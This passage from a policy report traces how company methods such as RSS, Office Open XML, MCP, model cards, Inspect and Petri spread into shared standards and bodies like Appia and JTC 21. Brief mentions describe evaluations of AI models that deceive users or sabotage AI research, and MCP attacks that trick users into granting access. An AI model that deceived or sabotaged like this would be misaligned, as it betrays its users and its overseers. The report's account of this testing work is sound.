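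The Chinese company Baidu and the French car-parts supplier Valeo both announced plans to use RSS, and Intel released software for it under an open licence. But a car that uses RSS can share a road with cars that don't, so rivals had no need to adopt it. In 2019 NVIDIA published its own model, the Safety Force Field, and Mobileye accused it of copying RSS.

Intel took the subject to the IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, and an Intel engineer, Jack Weast, led the working group. The standard, IEEE 2846, came out in 2022. For each driving scenario it covers, it lists the assumptions about other road users that any safety model has to include, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake, how quickly another car might accelerate or move sideways, and how long a driver might take to respond. It leaves the numerical values open and doesn't require RSS.

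This makes sense because braking depends on tyres and roads, and driving habits differ between countries. Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry, so the right value is partly a political choice. Mobileye's researchers had wanted regulators to settle it, and regulators have sometimes chosen their own figures. A 2020 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping set a minimum gap of 26.7 metres at 60 kilometres an hour, which falls between the two distances in the example.

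The effect of RSS on safety is difficult to judge because most of the evidence comes from simulations, and a company can adopt the formula without disclosing the values it uses. Weast and two safety specialists, Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, showed in 2019 that the basic formula needed corrections for slopes, curves and slippery roads. The proof that RSS rules prevent blameworthy crashes applies only where its assumptions hold.

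### Office Open XML

Microsoft's file formats were already a de facto standard when the company opened them. In the early 2000s most offices used Word and Excel, whose files were hard for other programs to read reliably. Some governments disliked having their archives depend on one company. In 2005 Massachusetts decided that state agencies should use OpenDocument, a rival format from an industry consortium. Microsoft responded by submitting its new format, Office Open XML, to Ecma International, a standards association with many corporate members. Ecma approved it in December 2006, and Massachusetts added it to its list of acceptable formats within a year.

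International approval was harder. ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), considered the format under a fast-track procedure, even though the specification was about 6,000 pages long. Approval needed the votes of two-thirds of the participating countries. In September 2007 only 17 of 32 voted in favour, and national bodies sent more than 3,500 comments. Delegates then had five days in Geneva to agree on changes, and voted on most in bulk without discussion. In March 2008 the format passed with 24 of 32 votes.

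Critics accused Microsoft of packing national committees. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee at the last minute, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in return. The Swedish institute annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once. ISO and IEC rejected appeals against the final decision from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela.

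A joint committee of ISO and IEC now maintains the standard, but most users follow whatever Microsoft implements in Office. The approved text has a "strict" version and a "transitional" one that keeps many features of old Office files. Office 2010 could read strict files but not write them. Later versions can write them but still save in the transitional form by default.

The process did improve the format. Microsoft's first version included instructions to imitate old programs such as Word 95 without fully explaining how those programs behaved, and the reviewers demanded explanations. Developers of other office programs can now consult a public specification and promise users that they can open Word files, though the layout sometimes shifts. Some governments that had wanted an alternative to Microsoft were not satisfied with a better-documented version of its format. Britain chose OpenDocument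 in 2014 for sharing editable government documents.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It lets an AI application connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's customer records. Connecting five AI applications to 20 sources could require 100 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 25 implementations with one, because each application and each source needs to support the protocol only once. Anthropic's rivals had the same problem, and OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025.

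Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. By February the foundation had 146 members (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon, credits neutral governance with allowing OpenAI and Anthropic to develop an extension together that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. Neutral governance may have made the extension possible, but it can't explain why OpenAI adopted the protocol nine months before the handover.

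MCP also shows that a standard can spread a risk along with a convenience. In older systems, a developer registers an application with a service before the two connect, so the service can check who is asking. MCP lets programs connect without any prior contact, and Nalley reports that attackers can trick users into granting them access. The protocol's maintainers are working on ways to identify applications and to test whether programs follow the rules.

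### What separates the cases

| | Do users need to match? | Who wanted the result? | Who took control? | What can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskMetrics | Slightly | Bank supervisors | A separate company, while supervisors set the rules for VaR | How often losses exceed the figure |
| SSL and TLS | Yes | Online shops and their customers | The IETF | Whether programs connect and whether attacks work |
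| RSS | No | Some carmakers and suppliers | The IEEE, for the assumptions only | Whether a car keeps its distance, if the values are public |
| Office Open XML | Yes | Governments buying software | ISO and IEC | Whether files open properly in other programs |
| MCP | Yes | Developers of AI applications | The Agentic AI Foundation | Whether programs connect |

SSL, Office Open XML and MCP spread mainly because adopters needed to be compatible with one another, a network effect of the kind Katz and Shapiro described. RiskMetrics spread without much of this pressure, because two banks can trade with each other while measuring their risks differently. Instead, supervisors encouraged adoption by lowering capital requirements for banks that used VaR. Mobileye's model had neither compatibility pressure nor a reward from regulators behind it, and it spread least.

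Giving up control of a method seems to matter more for keeping it in use than for getting it adopted. SSL and MCP were both popular before their makers gave up control, and Mobileye's model did not become widely used after the IEEE took up the subject. Rivals will often use a competitor's method if they need it badly enough, but they worry more once they have built products on it, because the owner could change it to suit itself. Microsoft's case is different because governments wanted a standards body's approval before they would buy, which gave the company a strong incentive to get it.

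What people can check also matters. Supervisors could test a VaR model by comparing its figures with actual results, and could raise a bank's capital requirement if the model failed. Losses should exceed a 99% figure on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year, so if they exceeded it on 12, the model was probably wrong. But this test counts the bad days without measuring the size of the losses, so a bank with the hidden 50 million dollar loss could pass for years. Anybody can work through the RSS formula, but the formula can't show whether 4 or 6 is the right value for b.

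### Why judgement spreads more slowly than an interface

An interface, such as SSL or MCP, is a rule for how two things connect, while a method of judgement is a way of deciding whether something is good enough. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) similarly distinguishes technical standards, which include interface designs, from management standards, which cover how organisations handle risks and duties. It argues that voluntary standards are a promising way to govern AI, partly because markets drive companies to adopt them.

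Markets enforce standards well for interfaces. A website that invents its own encryption loses its visitors on the first day, and the harm falls on its owner. A bank with a lenient risk model, by contrast, holds less capital and makes more money in most years, and when the model fails, other banks and taxpayers may share the loss. A developer with a lenient safety test can launch sooner. Both may eventually lose business, but only after something goes wrong and only if customers can trace the failure to the method.

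People also have more reason to disagree about judgements. Engineers didn't care much which sequence of messages opened an SSL connection, as long as it was secure and everybody used the same one. But carmakers care about the minimum gap between cars, because a longer gap makes a car slower and more irritating to ride in, while a shorter one makes a crash more likely. A company that adopts a competitor's numbers accepts the competitor's trade-off between these, and might have to defend it in court.

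The usual compromise is to standardise the form of a judgement and leave its content open. The IEEE listed the assumptions without setting their values. The Basel Committee went further and fixed the confidence level, the time period and the multiplier, but it let banks build the models. California similarly required AI developers to state capability thresholds but let them choose the thresholds. Companies accept such standards more easily because they keep most of their freedom. However, the results can look comparable when they aren't, and the Basel Committee decided how much of that freedom to take back only after a financial crisis and a series of tests.

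Most company frameworks for AI assurance contain both kinds of rule. Promptfoo and NVIDIA's garak could use the same file format for reporting attacks, and users would probably welcome this because they could combine results from both tools. Companies would find it much harder to agree on how many successful attacks should stop a launch, and a company that sells the model under test would have an interest in the answer.

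## How widely are the free AI tools and templates used?

A method can't become a standard until people outside the company that wrote it use it, and "use" can mean several things. A star on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, works like a bookmark, so it shows only that somebody noticed the project. A download shows that a person or a program fetched a copy. If a company's policy mentions a tool, someone in authority approved of it, though the engineers may never run it. The strongest evidence, and the hardest to collect, is that a team runs the tool or fills in the template on every project.

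Download counts can overstate how many people use a tool. Suppose an engineer at a bank installs a free fairness library once, and the bank's servers reinstall it before each of 20 automatic tests a day. After 100 working days, one user accounts for 2,001 downloads.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, point out that download counts on Hugging Face also include automatic retrievals by other software. They ranked 66,909 AI models by downloads and by likes, the site's version of stars. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Of the 967,002 models that were at least six months old and large enough to study, 93% had at most one like.

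### What people in industry report

The fullest evidence on routine practice comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies of how people in companies try to build AI responsibly. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only studies that gathered evidence from people working in industry, through interviews, surveys or workshops, for example. Two reviewers annotated every paper, and the whole team then grouped the findings into themes.

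In studies from before 2022, few participants knew much about Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AI Fairness 360 or Google's What-If Tool. Many had never heard of them, and researchers often had to introduce the software themselves. Since 2023, participants have described using such toolkits in their daily work, often to audit products. German practitioners in a 2025 study were customising SHAP and LIME, two free methods for estimating which inputs influenced a model's prediction, to show the features that mattered most to their clients and colleagues.

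Fairness testing became more regular over the same period. Participants in the earlier studies described finding biases by accident or starting informal checks after a casual chat at work. In one of the later studies, testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers supported them in learning the toolkits. Templates and guidelines also came into more regular use. Several studies reported more use of model cards, and product teams said Google's People + AI Guidebook had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked.

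Much of this use is shallow. More than 100 of the 161 studies found that tools and guidelines were too general for the work people were doing. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in America and Europe found that companies struggled to apply the guidelines published by big technology firms, because these didn't correspond to particular stages of development. Some people who would count as users also misunderstand the software. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In another, participants tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the column that recorded sex, although a model can often infer it from other data.

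The range of tools available may explain part of the problem. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) classified more than 220 tools in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* and found that most serve the designers and developers who handle data and build models. Few help the executives who decide whether to build a system at all. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any sign that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective.

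### How far to trust the review

The review shows the direction of change better than its size. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies observed people at work and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is people's own accounts of their jobs. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Deng and colleagues also don't estimate what share of companies use any given toolkit, so regular use may be common among large technology firms and rare elsewhere. Several studies found that start-ups had the least time and support for this work.

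Comparing the earlier and later studies mostly means comparing different people. By the time of the later studies, companies had created specialist jobs in responsible AI, and researchers could recruit the people who held them. The researcher Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this change in attitudes doesn't show how many of them had adopted a toolkit.

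The evidence is also geographically limited. Deng and colleagues put the share of studies with American participants at about 80% in one passage and 38% in another, so it is unclear how heavily the evidence leans on the United States. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes Fairlearn. All nine had also published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Both facts are reasons for caution about their report that practitioners widely praise the toolkits. But they also say plainly that people misuse the software, and that more than 120 studies found companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. A reviewer trying to promote Fairlearn would probably have said less about both problems.

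### Stars for the red-teaming tools

Most studies in the review concern older kinds of AI that predict or classify, such as a model that scores loan applications. They say little about the tools for attacking chatbots and agents, and for those the best public numbers are stars. Agent Security Index read the counts from GitHub on 9 November 2026:

| Tool | Released by | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | An independent company, now part of OpenAI | 26,998 |
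| garak | NVIDIA | 9,967 |
| A.I.G | Tencent | 7,447 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 4,777 |
| Inspect | UK government | 3,209 |

Promptfoo has almost six times as many stars as PyRIT, which is a meaningful lead. But the two tools have different audiences. Any developer building a chatbot might want Promptfoo, while Microsoft's PyRIT is for security specialists. PyRIT could be the usual choice in its smaller field and still have far fewer stars.

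Stars also don't measure use, since someone who starred garak in 2024 and never ran it still counts in 2026. Promptfoo's founders reported 350,000 users in March 2026, about 13 times its star count in November, but that figure doesn't show how many came back after trying it once. None of these numbers shows whether a team ever delayed a product because of what a tool found.

### Model cards are common, but often thin

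Researchers can study model cards more directly, because most of them are public. In *What's documented in AI*, a team mostly from Stanford, Cornell and Hugging Face examined every model on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so popular models usually came with some documentation.

The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

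| Section | Share of cards that had it |
|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% |
| Limitations | 17.4% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% |

Most developers described how they had built a model, but few reported how well it performed or where it might fail. Software had generated about 85% of the environmental sections automatically. The cards of the 100 most downloaded models were better, but only 39% discussed limitations. Evaluation sections tended to give one average score for a whole test, although Mitchell and colleagues designed the original template mainly to show results for separate groups of people.

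The same team ran an experiment that suggests why developers write model cards. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. A card can therefore work as advertising, which gives developers a reason to explain how to run a model but much less reason to list its faults.

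More models have cards now. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found them on 67% of 1.86 million models. But the shortest was 11 characters long, and half had fewer than about 240 words. When developers adapt an existing model, the new card tends to be shorter than the original's and more often relies on templates or automatically generated text. On Hugging Face, a "model card" is the text file on a model's page, so a count of cards includes many that take only the name from Google's nine-heading format.

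Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found model cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. About three-quarters of the cards contained some safety information, though often only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of any test. The amount of safety information depended mainly on which company had made the model, and hardly at all on how popular the model was.

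That last result seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues, who found that popular models had longer cards. But they compared the top tenth of models with the bottom four-fifths, and the popular models' cards stood out for their code examples and links as well as their length. Chae and colleagues looked only at the very top models and counted words related to safety. Both findings can be right if more popular models tend to have better instructions for use but not better warnings.

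The newest large count is less encouraging. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran an automatic tool over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found limitations documented for 16.7% of them and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8%. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which can't be right, because *What's documented in AI* had analysed many such statements in 2022. The tool therefore probably missed some documentation. Still, the figure for limitations is very close to the 17.4% of four years earlier, so there is little sign that cards have become fuller as their number has grown.

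*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored a smaller sample of 100 cards and found a similar pattern. More than 90 described the model's architecture, but only about 20 explained how to interpret the model's decisions.

The template may also become a formal standard. A September 2025 draft standard for documenting AI datasets and models contains a template for each. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses these templates as a reference for what a card should cover.

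### Frameworks from governments

Government agencies also give away assurance methods. In January 2023 the American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework doesn't test AI systems. A hospital might use it to decide who is responsible for a diagnostic model, what harm the model could do, how to measure that harm and what to do about it.

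Deng and colleagues' review includes two 2024 studies that found companies building NIST's framework into their own procedures to keep up with emerging rules and standards. That is little evidence of adoption for such a prominent document. Its vocabulary has spread further, including to its critics and to related work. Chae and colleagues took their list of safety topics from NIST, and Kuehnert and colleagues took their list of the people involved in an AI project. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives some protection from liability to companies that find their own violations while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI.

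Singapore's AI Verify combines a list of questions about a company's procedures with software that tests a model. By the time the government announced it in May 2022, ten organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines, had tried it or commented on it. The government released the code in June 2023. The original software tested conventional models but not chatbots, so the government later added Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models. It is hard to tell how many companies use either one regularly, partly because researchers have interviewed few practitioners in Asia.

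Public money doesn't guarantee that a framework will last. RAi UK describes a free toolkit, built by a team from the universities of Bristol and Antwerp, that helps small companies meet British and European transparency rules. The rules kept changing and the team couldn't keep updating the toolkit, so they looked for partners to take it over. A company with a product to sell has a commercial reason to pay for such maintenance.

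### Who uses Inspect

Inspect, the UK government's testing software, has the fewest stars of the five tools in the table above, but its known users include some of the most important testers of advanced AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in May 2024. Inspect runs a set of tasks on a model, scores the results and keeps detailed records so another team can repeat the test. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests.

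In June 2026 AISI published a list of users of its Inspect software. Apollo Research, a nonprofit when it adopted Inspect, studies whether AI systems deceive people. It tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own software, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. One was a sandbox, a sealed environment in which an AI agent can run code without touching real systems. METR, the evaluator that first proposed responsible scaling policies, built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and a METR staff member called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Other governments use it too. AISI has an interest in presenting its software as popular, but Apollo announced its decision separately.

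Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives as a reason that each developer benefits more when more developers use the same framework, because they can share tests in a common format. This is the kind of effect Katz and Shapiro described. It makes Inspect partly an interface, like the Model Context Protocol, and probably helps to explain why organisations with skilled engineers gave up their own software.

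The British government also gains from this. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024), which uses the institute's former name, argues that open code builds trust because independent researchers can examine it, and that the institute shapes public and industry debate through the risks it chooses to test for. A government that sells no AI models can be a more acceptable supplier than a company whose own models are under test, but its choice of tests still influences what others look for.

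The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a project that supports Inspect, sought 50,000 dollars in charitable donations through the website Manifund to continue their work. They listed the British and American government institutes and METR among their users.

### Did a government or a company supply the usual tool?

Companies have found it harder to get rivals to adopt their tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions or tasks, published since 2018. Developers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. One benchmark that Kaiyom and colleagues examined was Anthropic's free collection of 38,961 attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. In their table of prominent models, only three had published results on it, all of them Anthropic's. Other developers may have used it privately, but outsiders could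 not compare the results.

Anthropic has done better with Petri, which it released in October 2025. Petri uses one AI model to test another in simulated situations, such as a chance to deceive a user, and then uses a third model to score the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic has run it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI, a government institute that gives away its own testing software, made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

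Inspect is general software for running tests, while Petri is one way of testing for a particular kind of problem, and a tester can use both. For general testing software, the evidence favours the public body's tool, Inspect. It is the only tool here whose named users include several independent evaluators and more than one government. That conclusion covers only testing by outsiders. Most testing of advanced models happens inside the companies that build them, and they don't generally publish which software they use.

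### From published to required, release by release

The four stages described earlier roughly rank the releases by how far they have spread. A release counts as *expected* only if customers or peers would want an explanation from a company that ignored it.

| Release | Source | Furthest stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Google researchers | Required | US agencies must request a model, system or data card when buying a language model |
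| Frontier safety frameworks | Anthropic published the first | Required | California's law, with New York's and Illinois's to follow in January 2027 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Expected, at least in the United States | Companies' procedures and the Texas law |
| Inspect | UK government | Used, and close to expected among outside testers of advanced AI | METR, Apollo Research and other governments |
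| Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 | Microsoft and IBM | Used | Interviews since 2023 |
| Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT | OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft | Used | Stars, and Promptfoo's reported users |
| Petri | Anthropic | Used | Anthropic and AISI |
| AI Verify | Singapore's government | Used, though it is unclear how widely | The organisations that tried it before launch |
| Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Google | Published | An industry coalition maintains its data, but there is no count of users |
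| Responsible AI Toolkit | Infosys | Published | Open code, but no evidence of outside use |

Some of these placements are generous, because the federal purchasing rules and the state laws adopted a type of document but let companies decide most of its content.

SAIF may belong a stage higher, because security teams can follow a list of controls without leaving any public trace. The same is true of any framework that people read but don't download.

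The table also shows no software at the *required* stage. Buyers and regulators usually want a result and have little reason to care which program produced it. Two of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers asked for explanations, but those customers weren't asking for SHAP specifically. Similarly, a bank that measures fairness with its own code can satisfy its customers as well as one that uses Fairlearn. By contrast, a law can name a document such as a safety framework or a model card without favouring any company's product. Inspect could become an exception if the organisations that commission outside tests began to insist on results in its format, since a tester can't establish a shared format alone.

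## What changes when a company hands its framework to a shared body?

Rivals may worry that a company will change its framework to suit itself. The company can reassure them by giving the framework to a foundation or standards body in which they also have a say. The handover mainly changes who decides what the official version contains, and has much less effect on who does the work.

### What the company gives up and what it keeps

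Copyright often matters least, because an open licence already lets everyone copy and alter the code. The Linux Foundation generally lets contributors keep the copyright in what they write, as long as they license it to everybody. Formal standards bodies ask for more. At CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, experts who contribute text assign the organisations the right to exploit it, according to a February 2026 letter from the European Commission to the European Ombudsman. The experts may keep using the text themselves only if this doesn't harm the common work.

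A project's name is usually worth more than its copyright, because newcomers and auditors look for the name. Anyone can copy an open project, but the trademark owner can stop them from using its name. The Linux Foundation generally takes over the names of the projects it hosts. A company that later fell out with the other contributors could still copy the code, but it would have to rename its version.

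The largest thing a company gives up is the right to decide the next version, though it can keep a lot of influence without it. Suppose a cloud company gives its list of security controls to a committee where it and eight other firms have one vote each. It can no longer add a control that only its own product provides unless at least four other firms agree. But it still has four engineers who know the list well and work on it full time, while each of the other firms sends somebody for an hour a month. The company will write most of the proposals, and the committee will often have no other text to consider.

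Similarly, after Anthropic handed over the Model Context Protocol, the Agentic AI Foundation described Paul Carleton as both a core maintainer of the protocol and a member of Anthropic's technical staff. Users benefit from his expertise, and Anthropic keeps a say in the protocol without owning it.

Large companies can also have people on many committees at once, which few universities or charities could do. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists eight standards bodies and industry groups in which the company takes part, besides the new one that the post announces.

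### IBM's toolkit and Google's risk map

In 2020, IBM donated AI Fairness 360, along with toolkits for explaining models' decisions and testing models' resistance to attack, to the Linux Foundation's AI branch, now called LF AI & Data. Users noticed little difference, and IBM's researchers kept doing much of the maintenance. But IBM could no longer close the shared project or change its direction alone, which matters to IBM's competitors.

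The donation gave users less protection against neglect. A foundation provides a home, legal support and rules for making decisions, but it doesn't usually pay programmers to improve each project. If IBM moved its researchers to other work, other companies would have to supply their own, and many would rather use the toolkit without paying for its upkeep. A donation lets companies share decisions, but sharing the cost would take the kind of consortium that Lerner and Tirole expected.

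Google gave away less of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). In July 2024 it helped found the Coalition for Secure AI with IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The coalition is hosted by OASIS Open, a nonprofit that develops technical standards. In September 2025 Google donated SAIF data to the coalition in a machine-readable format, listing each risk, the controls against it and the parts of an AI system it affects. The coalition can now add risks that Google left out.

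However, Google kept publishing SAIF under its own name and released the second version a month after the donation, so the two lists can diverge. A supplier that claims to follow SAIF might mean Google's document, which only Google can change, or the coalition's risk map, which Google's competitors can also change. IBM's donation didn't create this ambiguity, because there is only one official AI Fairness 360.

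### The Appia Foundation

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which started without a finished framework from any company. Its 13 initial members agreed to write new specifications together, under a branch of the Linux Foundation that provides the legal structure for such work. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm supply models, platforms or computing. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens mostly use AI in their own industries. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells compliance software, and Armilla AI insures AI systems.

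A law may require the maker of a hiring tool to test it for bias, but an assessor still needs to know what evidence to ask for and when a result is good enough. Appia plans two layers of specifications to fill this gap. The Requirements and Guidance layer covers what a supplier has to do, such as testing for differences between groups of applicants. The Assessment Enablement layer covers how an assessor can tell whether the supplier has done it, which might include the groups to compare and the number of test applications to use.

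Appia will let anyone read and use the specifications for free. Some will refer to standards from ISO or similar bodies, though, so a company may have to buy those standards to follow a specification in full.

Nemko Digital (2026), Nemko's AI division, says the specifications should settle what an assessor is examining, who is responsible for each part, and what counts as good. Companies will probably find the last of these the hardest to agree on.

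### A hiring tool, from developer to employer

Nemko Digital uses recruitment software as an example. In a hypothetical case, the evidence would pass between three organisations: a developer that sells access to a language model, a software firm that uses the model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, and a hospital that buys the tool to help it recruit nurses.

The developer would show how it had trained and tested the model, using the specifications for model developers. The software firm would receive that evidence, so it wouldn't have to test the model again and would show only that it had built and tested the ranking tool properly. The hospital would receive both sets of evidence and add its own, such as proof that a trained member of staff reviews the rankings before rejecting anybody. Appia calls this *evidence pass-through*.

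The savings could be large. If assessing the model costs 50,000 dollars and 200 software firms build on it, separate assessments would cost 10 million dollars and mostly repeat one another. With pass-through, the developer pays for one assessment and can show confidential details to one assessor instead of 200 customers.

But sound evidence about each part doesn't guarantee that the whole tool is sound. Suppose the developer has shown that its model treats men's and women's applications alike. The software firm then instructs the model to prefer applicants without employment gaps, which pushes many mothers down the list. The developer's evidence is accurate but doesn't cover this problem, so the hospital depends on the software firm's tests to catch it. A mistake in the assessment of the model would also affect all 200 products, whereas one of 200 separate assessors might have noticed it.

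Evidence can also go out of date. If the developer updates the model a month after the assessment, the hospital holds evidence about a model it no longer uses. TRACE, another specification that the Linux Foundation has taken in, might help. It is backed by AMD, Intel and Microsoft and uses computer hardware to produce evidence of what an AI system ran, so in principle the hospital could check that its tool still used the model the assessor had examined. Appia's specifications would still have to define how big an update must be to require a new assessment.

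### Who writes Appia's criteria

According to the Appia Foundation, its members write the specifications in working groups open to every member. It offers three levels of membership. Contributors work on particular topics, general members can influence the whole programme, and a steering committee has the final say on matters such as whether Appia will run its own certification schemes.

Appia also plans an advisory board for universities, governments and civil society, but the members began drafting before the board existed. Advisers will be able to object to a criterion, but the members will already have chosen its subject and wording. The 13 initial members include no trade union, consumer group, university or regulator, and nobody who represents the nurses that the hospital's tool would rank. Anthropic, Amazon and Meta weren't initial members either.

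The members' interests differ, which offers some protection against weak criteria. Google and OpenAI have reason to want criteria that their models can pass cheaply. Mastercard and Siemens have to answer to their customers if an AI system fails, so they have more reason to want reliable evidence. Nemko earns money from assessments and would gain little from criteria so loose that nobody needed an assessor.

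Armilla has the clearest interest in accuracy, because an insurer loses money when a bad system passes. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, explains that an insurer has to estimate how likely each failure is and how much it would cost, and that benchmark scores rarely show how a system behaves in use. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 with support from fire insurers, whose tests helped buyers recognise safe electrical products. He also argues that evidence is more credible when it is based on a neutral body's criteria than on one company's framework. The precedent is encouraging, but fire insurers had a strong influence over that laboratory, whereas Armilla is one of the consortium's 13 members.

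It is also undecided who would check conformity. OpenAI expects third parties to do it, but Appia has deliberately left the design of certification schemes open. If developers could assess themselves, the 200 software firms would be passing on developers' descriptions of their own products.

### The formal route in Europe

The hospital's hiring tool would count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, as would many systems used in education, policing and lending. Makers of such systems must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021.

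A harmonised standard has a legal effect that Appia's specifications lack. Once the Commission approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the duties it covers. An authority that doubted the hiring tool would therefore have to show what was wrong with it. Appia warns that meeting its specifications is a technical result and doesn't make a company compliant with any law.

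Outsiders can object at several points before a standard has this effect. Anyone can comment on the finished draft during a public enquiry. National standards bodies normally vote on it, and the Commission then checks it against the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can still object formally after the standard is cited.

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, could not satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the ISO definition could have weighed harm to job applicants against its own profit.

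JTC 21 had already spent more than a year arguing about ISO 42001, according to *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. The group reports that large American technology companies pushed the committee to adopt the ISO text. A Microsoft employee had edited that text and was also the committee's editor on the subject. So a company can shape a formal standard without donating a framework. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told the group that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions and that "those who already have a policy can set the frame."

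### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. The Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who claimed to take part, or whom others described as taking part, and found 143:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
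| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of the experts the Observatory identified. The Commission put the total at more than 200, so the Observatory missed at least a quarter of them. The Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the work online, but this is doubtful, because consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and may advertise their committee work more often than civil servants do. If so, the 55% is too high.

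The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. Outsiders can't check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. A year earlier the Commission had told the Observatory that "the industry still represents the majority of participants".

Both counts could be roughly right if many consultants described themselves as independent. Without the consultancies, the corporate share of the Observatory's sample falls to 38%. The consultants' clients would then matter, but consultants don't have to disclose them.

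Numbers also don't measure influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One expert told the Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to share a manager. National bodies vote on the standards, while the four groups that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can't. But the small business group convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions' group leads the committee's work on inclusiveness.

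The time required and the secrecy of the process still keep others out. Most of the experts interviewed for Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) described barriers that made it very difficult for civil society to participate meaningfully. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the trade union group publishes to open up the process, says that projects in progress are confidential.

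The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, including disclosure of members' affiliations. The Commission replied that rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that it would have to assess how disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

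The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 largely supported the Commission. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

### Late standards and postponed duties

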